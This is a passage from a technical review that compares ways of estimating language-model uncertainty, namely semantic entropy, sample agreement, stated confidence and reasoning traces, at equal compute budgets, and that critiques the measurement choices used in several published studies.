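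| P(True), with the samples shown | 0.698 | the same ten samples, plus one judgement |
| Classifier on the model's hidden state | 0.687 | almost nothing, after training on 400 labelled questions |

Here grouping by meaning added 0.10. One likely reason is that the models answered in full sentences, averaging 96 characters, which can be reworded in far more ways than a two-word trivia answer. Temperature may also have contributed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at the usual setting of 1, but Kuhn and colleagues had found that both entropies worked best at 0.5 and warned that a setting of 1 would significantly weaken plain entropy as a baseline.

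Both studies used the form of P(True) that shows the model its own samples. So, given the same ten samples, counting meanings predicted errors better than asking the model to judge an answer while showing it those samples. This may not hold for stronger models, since Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size.

The only single-pass score in the table is the classifier, a logistic regression on the hidden state (the vector of internal activations) at the end of the text. It trailed by 0.10 but used a tiny fraction of the compute at run time. Neither study included the simplest single-pass score, the likelihood of one answer, which later scored slightly higher than the entropies in one of the two tests described above and lower in the other.

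Farquhar and colleagues also checked 150 factual claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people. For each claim, they had the model write six questions that the claim might answer, then answer each question three more times. This took 20 calls per claim, including two to write the questions. One baseline used a single call to ask the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, but no one tested the baseline with an equal budget by letting the model reason about the claim for another 19 calls' worth of text.

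In a University of Oxford announcement of the results, the senior author, Yarin Gal, called computing semantic uncertainty "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. He may well be right that the benefit justifies the extra compute, but that doesn't settle whether the same compute would do more good if used another way.

### Agreement and stated confidence

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared agreement among several answers with the confidence stated in a single answer. They asked GPT-3.5 questions on school mathematics, law, dates, business ethics and general reasoning. Agreement among five reasoned answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, while the confidence stated in a single reasoned answer had 0.564, which is not much better than guessing. The gap was larger on the mathematics problems, at 0.927 against 0.548.

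They also tried a prompt that asks for several best guesses in one reply, with a probability for each. It averaged 0.652, and its calibration error was slightly lower than that of five samples (0.178 against 0.187). Most of sampling's remaining lead over this prompt comes from mathematics. On the other four question sets, sampling averages 0.681 and the list prompt 0.669, with the list prompt scoring higher on two of them. If sampling helps by revealing rival answers, a prompt that makes the model list them should recover part of the benefit, and it did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the list prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so the answers being scored were different.

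Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with eleven models, nine reasoning datasets and 40 samples per question. They measured agreement by the leading answer's share of the samples, the entropy of the answers, and the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25.

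With GPT-4, agreement (the leading answer's share of the samples) had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, agreement scored 0.151 and the best P(True) baseline scored 0.179. For the open models, the baseline was the average token probability of the output. With the largest Llama model, agreement scored 0.154 and the baseline 0.252. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, agreement scored 0.202 and the baseline 0.514.

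Token probabilities may still have been useful despite scoring 0.514, which is far worse than always saying 50%. The Brier score penalises a bad scale as well as a bad ranking, and rescaling can often fix the scale. GPT-3.5's stated confidence also did worse than a constant 50%, at 0.271, as did agreement on the preference-trained version of Olmo, at 0.268. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues tuned a cut-off for each score and used it to sort right answers from wrong ones, which removes most of the problem of scale. On school mathematics, agreement performed more than twice as well as stated confidence. With GPT-3.5 on puzzles about family relations, the methods performed similarly.

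Forty samples were also more than necessary. In Lyu and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, the gains flattened after 15 to 20 samples, and three to five already gave much more reliable estimates than one. Xiong and colleagues found the same flattening with up to 13 samples. Much of the reported advantage would therefore remain with about five generations, a smaller budget difference, though the budgets would still be unequal.

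Sampling did not always perform best. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé gave two models four labelling tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, agreement among four samples had an AUROC of 0.573. The label's probability scored 0.623 and stated confidence 0.661, both with less than half the compute. Theory predicts that the label's probability will beat agreement on very short answers, because one pass computes the probabilities that samples only estimate. When the model reasoned first, the AUROC fell to 0.529 for the label's probability and rose to 0.622 for agreement, again as theory predicts. Stated confidence still scored highest, at 0.659.

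### What an equal budget means

Researchers can match methods on generated tokens, arithmetic operations, delay or price, but two methods that match on one of these can differ greatly on another.

Generated tokens are the easiest to count. The sentence-length answers in Farquhar and colleagues' tests averaged 96 characters, or about 27 tokens at 3.5 characters each. This estimate assumes that stating a confidence takes five more tokens and that the system draws ten samples in addition to the answer it gives the user. For a question that needs reasoning, it adds a trace of 1,024 tokens, the limit Merdjanovska and colleagues set for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though many reasoning models write far more.

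| Tokens generated | Short answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 27 | 1,051 |
| Answer and stated confidence | 32 | 1,056 |
| Answer and ten samples | 297 | 11,561 |

Sampling uses about ten times as many tokens as stated confidence in both columns, but the absolute difference is much larger for the reasoning question. With the same budget as sampling, a model answering the short question in a single pass could write another 265 tokens before stating its confidence, enough for a few paragraphs to re-examine its answer. On the reasoning question, it could write another 10,505. None of the studies described so far gave the single pass these extra tokens.

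Most of the uncertainty lies in which trace the model takes, so ten final answers sampled after the same trace would nearly always agree. Writing one trace and resampling only the answer would add 270 tokens to the reasoning question instead of 10,510, but it would miss most of that uncertainty.

All the samples share the same prompt, so a system that stores its intermediate results needs to process the prompt only once. Suppose the question comes with a 2,000-token document and the answer takes 27 tokens. Eleven separate requests process 22,297 tokens, eleven times as many as one request. With a shared prompt the total is 2,297, only 13% more than for one answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues counted input and output tokens for every call, so their four samples used 4.0 times as many tokens as a bare label. Asking for a confidence along with the label used 1.7 times as many, because the extra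 request and the number add many tokens relative to such a short label. With reasoning, the multiples were 4.1 for the four samples and 1.2 for the added confidence.

Sampling is faster than a single pass with the same total number of tokens, because the samples don't depend on each other and can run in parallel. At 50 tokens per second, a 27-token answer takes about half a second, and eleven of them in parallel take little longer if the hardware has enough capacity. A single pass of 297 tokens takes six seconds, since each token has to wait for the one before it. For the reasoning question, the parallel samples finish in about 21 seconds, depending on the longest trace, while a single trace with the same total number of tokens takes nearly four minutes.

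Prices vary by provider, but output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost five times as much, ten extra samples on the 2,000-token document multiply the bill by 1.6 when the provider charges for the prompt once, and by 11 when it charges full price for it with every request.

Grouping samples by meaning takes computation that token counts often leave out. Sorting ten samples takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison run in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used a comparison model with 1.5 billion parameters and considered the added computation small, because that model judges a pair faster than the main model generates one token. They are right about delay, but grouping can still take more operations than generating the samples. The number of operations grows roughly with model size times tokens processed, so generating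 ten 27-token samples from a 30-billion-parameter model takes 270 × 30 = 8,100 units. With a 20-token question, each comparison reads 94 tokens, because the input contains two answers, each with a copy of the question. Grouping then takes between 18 × 94 × 1.5 ≈ 2,500 units and 90 × 94 × 1.5 ≈ 12,700 units, or from a third to one and a half times as many as generating the samples.

Farquhar and colleagues did the grouping with GPT-3.5 instead, which can take up to 90 calls to a second large model for each question. So even when semantic entropy and plain entropy are compared on the same number of samples, semantic entropy uses more compute. It also uses information from another model about which sentences mean the same thing. When the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, a few lines of code can compare them, so no second model is needed.

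### Measurement choices that reverse a ranking

Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair result, because the way researchers measure the scores can also decide which one wins.

One common fault is to compare scores for different answers. A sampling method often returns the majority answer, while a single-pass method returns the first answer it wrote. Voting corrects many unstable errors, which are the ones that disagreement detects well. The remaining errors tend to be stable, so the sampling method can have more correct answers but a lower AUROC. To avoid this problem, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, require that all scores and the correctness label refer to the same answer. When they broke this rule by measuring the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own, the score fell by an average of 0.458 in the prompt that had produced the model's answer.

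Tied scores are a subtler problem. Four samples can give only a handful of agreement levels, and stated confidence is hardly finer. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's stated confidence took only eight values across 872 film-review sentences and was exactly 95% more than half the time. A cut-off for holding back the least certain answers can't separate answers with the same score. On this dataset, holding back 23.6% of the answers brought accuracy on the rest to 97.9%, but reaching 98% required holding back 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between.

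Ties can also distort a summary measure. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share held back. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system holds back everything. Some researchers join the available points with straight lines, while others use steps, which credit a method only with accuracy it can reach. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683.

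A made-up case shows how this happens. Suppose all four samples agree on 80% of questions, with 70% accuracy, and the remaining questions share one lower score, with 45% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 65%. The area is 0.69 with steps and 0.815 with straight lines, because the last line climbs from 0.70 to 1 across a stretch where no cut-off exists. A score that is the same for every question carries no information, yet its area with straight lines is even larger, at 0.825. With steps, its area is 0.65, the same as the overall accuracy.

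Scores bunched at the top of the scale can also look better than they are on tests of consistency, because a model that is almost always 100% confident has little room to be inconsistent. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration alone is a poor test and add tests of whether confidences obey the laws of probability. For example, a model shouldn't be more confident about a two-step question than about the second step alone when given the answer to the first. Agreement among 16 samples from a Qwen reasoning model broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, while scores bunched near certainty broke it on 4.9%.

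On 1,500 hard factual questions, agreement nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for P(True). Choosing a monitor by the consistency test alone would therefore have meant choosing a worse one. Matta and colleagues attribute the violations to the model, but chance probably produced some of them, because a share of 0.6 among 16 samples has a standard error of 0.12. The budgets were again unequal, since each agreement score took 16 generations and a judge model to group them, while the other two needed one generation and a follow-up question.

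The length of an answer can affect both its confidence score and its grade. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. If the reference answer is "London", the reply "London" scores 1 in the usual version of the measure, but "The engineer was born in London" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is marked wrong. The longer reply will usually also have a lower total probability, so a confidence score based on that probability would appear to detect an error when it only reflected the reply's length. Farquhar and colleagues found word overlap unusable for full sentences and had GPT-4 grade the answers instead.

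A stricter grading rule can also nearly erase a difference between methods. When Kuhn and colleagues required an exact match on CoQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.767 to 0.675 and that of plain entropy from 0.753 to 0.673, narrowing the gap from 0.014 to 0.002. They considered exact matching too demanding for CoQA, where correct answers vary a lot in wording.

Kim and Kang found that the largest effect came from the text placed before an answer when measuring its probability, a detail that papers often don't report. Using five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's length-normalised probability after different prompts. This probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an average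 AUROC of 0.702. Changing the prompt changed whether probability or stated confidence scored higher in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 8 of those the change was too large to put down to chance.

Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Stated confidence led by 0.153 when the prompt contained only the question, but trailed by 0.019 when Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short answer.

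Kim and Kang didn't test any sampling methods, but the size of the shift matters for every comparison that uses token probabilities as the low-compute baseline. The shift of 0.189 is nearly twice the lead that semantic entropy had over any baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. Choices such as which prompt to read the probabilities in may also partly explain why the two tests of a single greedy likelihood reached opposite conclusions. For a model that scores its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, because the score will be used in that setting.

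## Experiments that match thinking tokens against samples

Podolak and Verma made the comparison missing from the earlier studies. They let a model reason for about as many tokens as ten sampled answers take, asked it for a confidence score, and tested whether that score predicted errors as well as semantic entropy did.

Podolak and Verma used DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B on outputs from its own larger model, R1. The 270 questions came from five public datasets. TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU (exam questions) mostly test recall, while GSM8K (school problems) and AIME 2024 (a competition for strong students) test mathematics. The researchers removed the answer options from the MMLU questions, so the model had to write every answer itself.

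A program cut the reasoning trace off at a set budget. If the reasoning ended early, the program appended "Wait" and made the model continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. For semantic entropy, the model answered each question ten times without reasoning, at about 22 tokens per answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grouped the answers by meaning, and the most common answer was graded as right or wrong.

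| Questions | Score | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
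| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

### How much of the gap the extra tokens close

If sampling did better only because it used more compute, the two scores with about 220 tokens should be nearly equal. One way to measure how close they come is

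share of the gap closed = (AUROC after reasoning − AUROC without) / (AUROC of semantic entropy − AUROC without)

Extra tokens account for about 50% of sampling's advantage over all questions on this test (0.16 / 0.32). Their share is about 78% on factual questions (0.18 / 0.23) and 52% on mathematics (0.14 / 0.27).

Podolak and Verma nevertheless conclude that compute, rather than the choice of method, is the decisive factor. This is hard to reconcile with their own results on mathematics, where stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only at about 3,500 tokens, more than fourteen times what the ten short answers used. If one method needs fourteen times the tokens to rank answers about as well, the choice of method matters a great deal. Podolak and Verma do acknowledge that semantic entropy uses tokens somewhat more efficiently.

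The overall score of 0.72 for stated confidence is oddly low, below both of its subject scores (0.84 and 0.73). Pooling the questions adds pairs of answers from different subjects, such as a right answer about history and a wrong one in algebra. Stated confidence must have ordered those pairs worse than pairs within one subject. A stated 90% probably meant something different in mathematics than in history. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem, since its overall score of 0.88 lies between its two subject scores. Part of the overall gap between the two methods therefore comes from stated confidence using a different scale in each subject, which a separate cut-off for each subject would fix.

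The sample is also small. Podolak and Verma's error margins cover only repeated runs on the same questions, and would be wider if they also covered the choice of questions. By a standard approximation, the overall difference of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If about 130 of the questions were factual, the difference of 0.05 on those questions has a standard error of about 0.05, so the experiment doesn't show whether semantic entropy was still ahead on them.

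### Different answers and a missing control

The two methods scored different answers. Out of 100 mathematics problems, the majority answer from ten quick attempts was right on 25, while the answer after reasoning was right on 56. A quick answer to a competition problem is often little more than a guess, and ten guesses differ from one another, so entropy flags them easily. Reasoning corrects many of those errors, and the ones that remain are probably harder to detect. The scores of 0.86 and 0.73 come from tasks of different difficulty, which probably favours semantic entropy.

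Accuracy also matters when choosing between the two methods. A perfect filter on the quick answers could pass on at most 25 correct answers per 100 problems, whereas the reasoned answers include 56 correct ones. Podolak and Verma similarly note that the gain in accuracy may be worth more than the loss in ranking. A cleaner experiment would apply both scores to the reasoned answer, for instance by testing whether disagreement among ten quick answers predicts that the reasoned answer is wrong.

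The factual questions avoid most of this problem. Reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 0.51 to 0.53, so a different mix of easy and hard errors can explain little of the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. With reasoning, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This is the paper's strongest result, and it is surprising because reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact.

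The experiment also lacks a control condition in which the model uses as many tokens without raising rival answers, so it can't separate the effect of compute from that of exposure to alternatives. A third possible cause of the improvement is the prompt's instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence while reasoning. Because of that instruction, longer traces probably also contained more remarks about confidence.

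Podolak and Verma also argue that the model has no internal confidence it can read out, since its stated confidence was nearly worthless without reasoning. But without reasoning, the model still scored 0.66 on factual questions, well above guessing, using only 16 tokens. Poor stated confidence also doesn't show that the model lacks internal confidence. Studies of hidden states test directly whether it has any.

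### Reading confidence off the trace

If stated confidence only summarises what appears in the trace, another model should be able to reconstruct it by reading the trace. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's traces to GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the final answer, and computed the entropy of its prediction. When GPT-4o-mini saw almost none of the trace, its uncertainty was barely related to DeepSeek's. When it saw 3,400 tokens, its uncertainty detected DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They take this to mean that the text contains nearly all of the confidence signal.

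The two scores agreed less than those figures suggest. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Two scores can be equally good at detecting errors and still detect different ones.

The reader may also have used its own knowledge. A trace usually opens by restating the question, and GPT-4o-mini can answer many trivia questions. If the trace opens by asking who set up the Athenian council of 500, the reader can answer for itself and become uncertain when the trace moves toward a different answer. That would catch errors without relying on DeepSeek's confidence. The reader was more likely to do this because it was instructed that its list of possible answers should include the correct one. The condition with no trace doesn't rule the problem out, because removing the trace also removes the reader's only source for the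 question. Better controls would have been a reader given the question alone or one with less knowledge than DeepSeek.

Even a test using a reader with no knowledge of its own wouldn't show where the confidence comes from. A model with an internal signal of uncertainty would probably write a more hesitant trace when its uncertainty is high, and the reader would detect that hesitation. The abstract of the Podolak and Verma workshop version, published six months after the preprint, has the same main conclusion but no longer mentions the reader.

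### What in the reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, came closer to the missing control. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models, all of about 32 billion parameters, on six question sets. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They report that the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The published tables give two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, identical figures throughout, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving either out would not change the pattern.)

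Reasoning often improved calibration more than ranking. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1-32B had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 compared with 0.769). The non-reasoning model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of either 85% or 95%. Between two GLM models, reasoning raised AUROC much more, from 0.675 to 0.777.

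More text alone did not produce these gains. The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning. Yoon and colleagues cut off both kinds of trace at eleven points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' confidence improved steadily as the trace went on. The ordinary models mostly showed no clear trend, and on one of the two factual sets they did best before writing anything. This is evidence against the simplest compute explanation, that any extra tokens help.

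One trace shows how the reasoning models differ. Asked about the council of 500, DeepSeek-R1-32B answered "Cleisthenes" each time the experimenters interrupted it. But its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when it ruled him out.

To find out which parts of a trace matter, Yoon and colleagues edited DeepSeek's traces and had the model answer again from the edited text. In one version, they cut the closing passage about confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, it removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the reasoning that supported the final answer. NonambigQA, the second question set here, contains search-engine questions with a single clear answer.

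| Trace the model saw | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.782 | 0.042 | 0.749 | 0.195 |
| No closing passage on confidence | 0.763 | 0.063 | 0.718 | 0.187 |
| No hedges | 0.837 | 0.109 | 0.784 | 0.262 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.734 | 0.161 | 0.728 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.689 | 0.150 | 0.618 | 0.359 |

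Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. The calibration results strongly support this. Without the alternatives, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace at all.

For ranking, by contrast, the straight-line traces kept about half of the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA (0.045 of 0.093) and most of it on NonambigQA (0.110 of 0.131). They may have kept more, because GPT-4.1 edited only the text before the closing passage on confidence. Compared with traces that lack that passage, removing the alternatives lowered AUROC by 0.029 on TriviaQA and did not lower it on NonambigQA.

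These edits shortened the traces as well as removing the alternatives. In one published example, about whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish, the trace shrank from roughly 250 words to 60. Much of the improvement in ranking therefore remained after most of the tokens and all of the written alternatives were gone, which neither the compute explanation nor the self-sampling explanation predicts. A trace may help by showing whether the model can recall anything that supports its answer. A model that can recall that the Danish royal family awards the order has better grounds for confidence than one that can only repeat "Denmark".

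The control is imperfect because DeepSeek had already compared the alternatives before GPT-4.1 deleted them. The remaining text may reflect the result of that comparison, for example in how much support there was to keep. A proper test would make the model write only support for one answer from the start, at the same length as a trace that compares alternatives.

Hedges mattered for calibration but not for ranking. Without them, the model was overconfident and put nearly every TriviaQA answer at either 95% or 65%, but the answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% generally wrong. So a reader model that only counted hedging words would probably miss much of what makes DeepSeek's confidence useful.

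Yoon and colleagues also produced the effect in ordinary models by showing them three examples of DeepSeek's reasoning. AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 for the GLM model and from 0.714 to 0.784 for the Qwen model. For the baselines, the models gave their answer and confidence in two separate turns, which made the baselines weaker than the one-turn prompt used elsewhere in the paper. Compared with the one-turn prompt, five of the six combinations of model and question set still improved, but the Qwen model got worse on NonambigQA.

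### When longer reasoning makes confidence worse

Yoon and colleagues also used Podolak and Verma's "Wait," trick to force a model to continue past its natural stopping point, and found that this didn't reliably improve calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets and measured the calibration error of the models' stated confidence.

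Their averages point the other way, since calibration improved with effort overall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and the calibration error fell by 5.5. But a lower calibration error can come from better answers alone. When a model is overconfident at every level,

calibration error = average confidence − accuracy

so with unchanged confidence the error should have fallen by the full 10.8 points. It fell by about half of that, which implies that average confidence rose by roughly five points. The models became more accurate and more confident together, and accuracy happened to rise faster.

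Mei and colleagues found that every model's accuracy on SimpleQA was below 40%. More effort barely improved accuracy and increased the calibration error. On questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

This last measurement is less damaging than it sounds. Accuracy on those questions is zero by construction, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. The 7-point rise shows that o3-mini's stated confidence rose on wrong answers, but not whether it rose by more on correct ones. If confidence went from 80% to 87% on wrong answers and from 85% to 97% on correct ones, the gap between them would widen and a monitor might work better. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether this happened.

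Most of the apparent conflict with the other two studies comes from how much reasoning each study used as its starting point. Podolak and Verma got their largest gains from the first few hundred tokens, and Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The lowest setting Mei and colleagues tested already included some reasoning. It is quite possible that adding some reasoning helps a lot, and that adding much more helps only when it also improves the answers.

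Results on hard factual questions still conflict. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, confidence kept getting better at ranking right factual answers above wrong ones as traces grew, even though accuracy did not improve. Over all questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right ones stayed near 95%. Mei and colleagues found that confidence outpaced accuracy on SimpleQA. The choice of measure and the prompt could each explain some of this difference, since only Podolak and Verma told the model to keep reconsidering its confidence.

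How a model uses its extra tokens seems to affect its calibration. Mei and colleagues also gave each question's trace to a fresh session of a reasoning model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error, while a request to find flaws reduced it. In one case, a model had dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence. The right answer was 1969, and the search for flaws lowered its confidence to 20%. The method helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

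Other reports that long reasoning harms calibration are weaker evidence than their titles suggest. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. But the model had to guess how confident human experts had been in each statement, which is a different skill from judging its own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested thinking budgets on only 47 trick questions, and the one model with results at several budgets had its lowest calibration error at the largest budget.

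Zeng et al. (2025) found that when models choose how long to reason, they tend to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. This doesn't contradict Mei and colleagues. Models probably think longer about questions they find hard, so length can signal difficulty across questions even if extra thinking raises confidence on any one of them. A fixed budget, like Podolak and Verma's, removes that signal.

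Sampling may have a more basic advantage over longer thinking on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer thinking did not reliably help, while drawing more samples reduced false answers in every model tested. This was mostly because the models declined to answer more often, and accuracy did not consistently improve. The benefit thus came largely from better decisions about when to decline, which confidence scores are meant to guide.

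### A later test at equal token budgets

Podolak and Verma compared two extreme ways to divide 220 tokens, either into ten 22-token answers or into a single trace. The same choice involves far more tokens when each sample needs its own reasoning trace. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) includes such a comparison for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics, physics and psychology. At matched token budgets, self-consistency was a markedly weaker uncertainty signal when samples contained long reasoning than when they were short, while stated confidence remained a strong one.

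Part of the reason may be that long traces leave room for fewer samples, and two or three samples allow very few levels of agreement. Del and colleagues also point out that one long trace can consider and discard several candidate answers, so it may already contain some of the uncertainty that shows up only across samples in an ordinary model. Across their three reasoning models, agreement needed about five full traces on science questions to rank answers as well as the confidence stated after a single trace (0.732 against 0.738).

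That reverses the order Podolak and Verma found, though Del and colleagues didn't strictly replicate their experiment. They used other models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and they measured agreement by the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The two results are compatible if the better method depends on the length of each sample. When the model can answer briefly, ten short answers are a good use of 220 tokens. When every sample requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, asking for a confidence at the end of the first trace gives more information per token than generating a second trace to see whether it agrees.

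## Experiments that combine agreement with stated confidence

A second reasoning trace takes thousands of tokens, but it usually ends with a second stated confidence as well as a second answer. A system that has already drawn several samples can therefore use both agreement and stated confidence with almost no extra compute. Experiments can then test the earlier prediction that, if the two signals measure different quantities, combining them should beat using either one at the same budget.

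Combining agreement with stated confidence can improve results even if both measure the same quantity, because two noisy measurements are better than one. Agreement is very noisy with only two samples, so a gain there is weaker evidence that the two measure different things than a gain that persists as the number of samples grows.

### An early hybrid

The idea is older than reasoning models. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, argued that a model might give the same nonsensical answer every time, so that agreement raises no alarm, and still recognise the problem when someone asks about it directly. Their score was

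confidence = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-reflection

The consistency score measured how little five additional samples, each generated with step-by-step reasoning, contradicted the original answer. The self-reflection score came from asking the model twice whether its answer was correct, with "correct" counted as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0.

With GPT-3.5, the hybrid's AUROC averaged 0.866 across two sets of school mathematics problems, a commonsense test and a trivia test. Self-reflection alone averaged 0.708, and a sampling baseline averaged 0.651. This comparison overstates the benefit of combining the two methods, because the sampling baseline also lacked the reasoning prompt and a check for exact matches. Without the reasoning prompt, the hybrid's AUROC fell to 0.794, so about a third of its lead over sampling came from the better samples that the prompt produced.

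Chen and Mueller do not report a comparison with five reasoned samples without self-reflection. They write that their baseline scores lower than the hybrid even with twice as many samples, but the table they cite contains only the hybrid's scores. In that table, going from five samples to ten raised the hybrid's average by about 0.01.

### Two signals from the same traces

Del and colleagues ran the comparison that the earlier work lacked. They used three open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B at its high effort setting, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 17 tasks were divided into mathematics (three), STEM subjects other than mathematics (eight), and "humanities" (six), a mixed group that included law, psychology and business. Each sample could be up to 60,000 tokens long and ended with an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100.

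For each question, they generated a pool of ten samples. They then repeatedly drew K samples from the pool, calculated the AUROC and averaged the results. Every score applied to the majority answer, with a random choice if there was a tie. Agreement was self-consistency, and the other two scores were

stated confidence = average confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer

combined = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × stated confidence

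At any given K, all three scores come from the same traces and apply to the same answers. This removes two of the faults that spoiled earlier comparisons, unequal budgets and scores for different answers.

| AUROC | Samples | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Mathematics without AIME | 2 | 0.765 | 0.647 | 0.816 |
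| Mathematics without AIME | 8 | 0.812 | 0.742 | 0.856 |
| STEM | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| STEM | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples scored higher than using either signal alone over eight. Combining the signals also improved the score much more than adding a second sample did. In STEM, stated confidence alone scored 0.738 with one sample and 0.758 with two, while the combined signals scored 0.802 with the same two.

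Much of Del and colleagues' evidence that the signals complement each other most in mathematics, the main subject of reinforcement learning for reasoning, comes from AIME, a competition set with only 60 problems. AIME is one of three mathematics tasks and counts for a third of the average. GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer from eight samples was right on 98.2% of these problems, so its AUROC there depends on about one wrong answer. Stated confidence also did unusually badly on AIME, and Del and colleagues found that a plainer request for a confidence level improved it substantially. Without AIME, the gain from one stated confidence to two combined samples shrinks from 0.129 to 0.079, close to the 0.064 in both other groups.

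Stated confidence beat agreement at eight samples on most tasks, but agreement led in law (0.668 to 0.594), on AIME (0.900 to 0.817) and, narrowly, in physics and engineering. Combining both signals from two samples beat the better single signal from eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, AIME and GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

The comparison of two samples with eight isn't quite fair, because the two methods can choose different answers. The majority of eight is right more often than the majority of two (91.9% against 89.6% in mathematics), and the errors that remain after a larger vote are probably harder to detect. A second sample improves the confidence score but not the accuracy, since choosing at random between two different answers is no better than taking the first.

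### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

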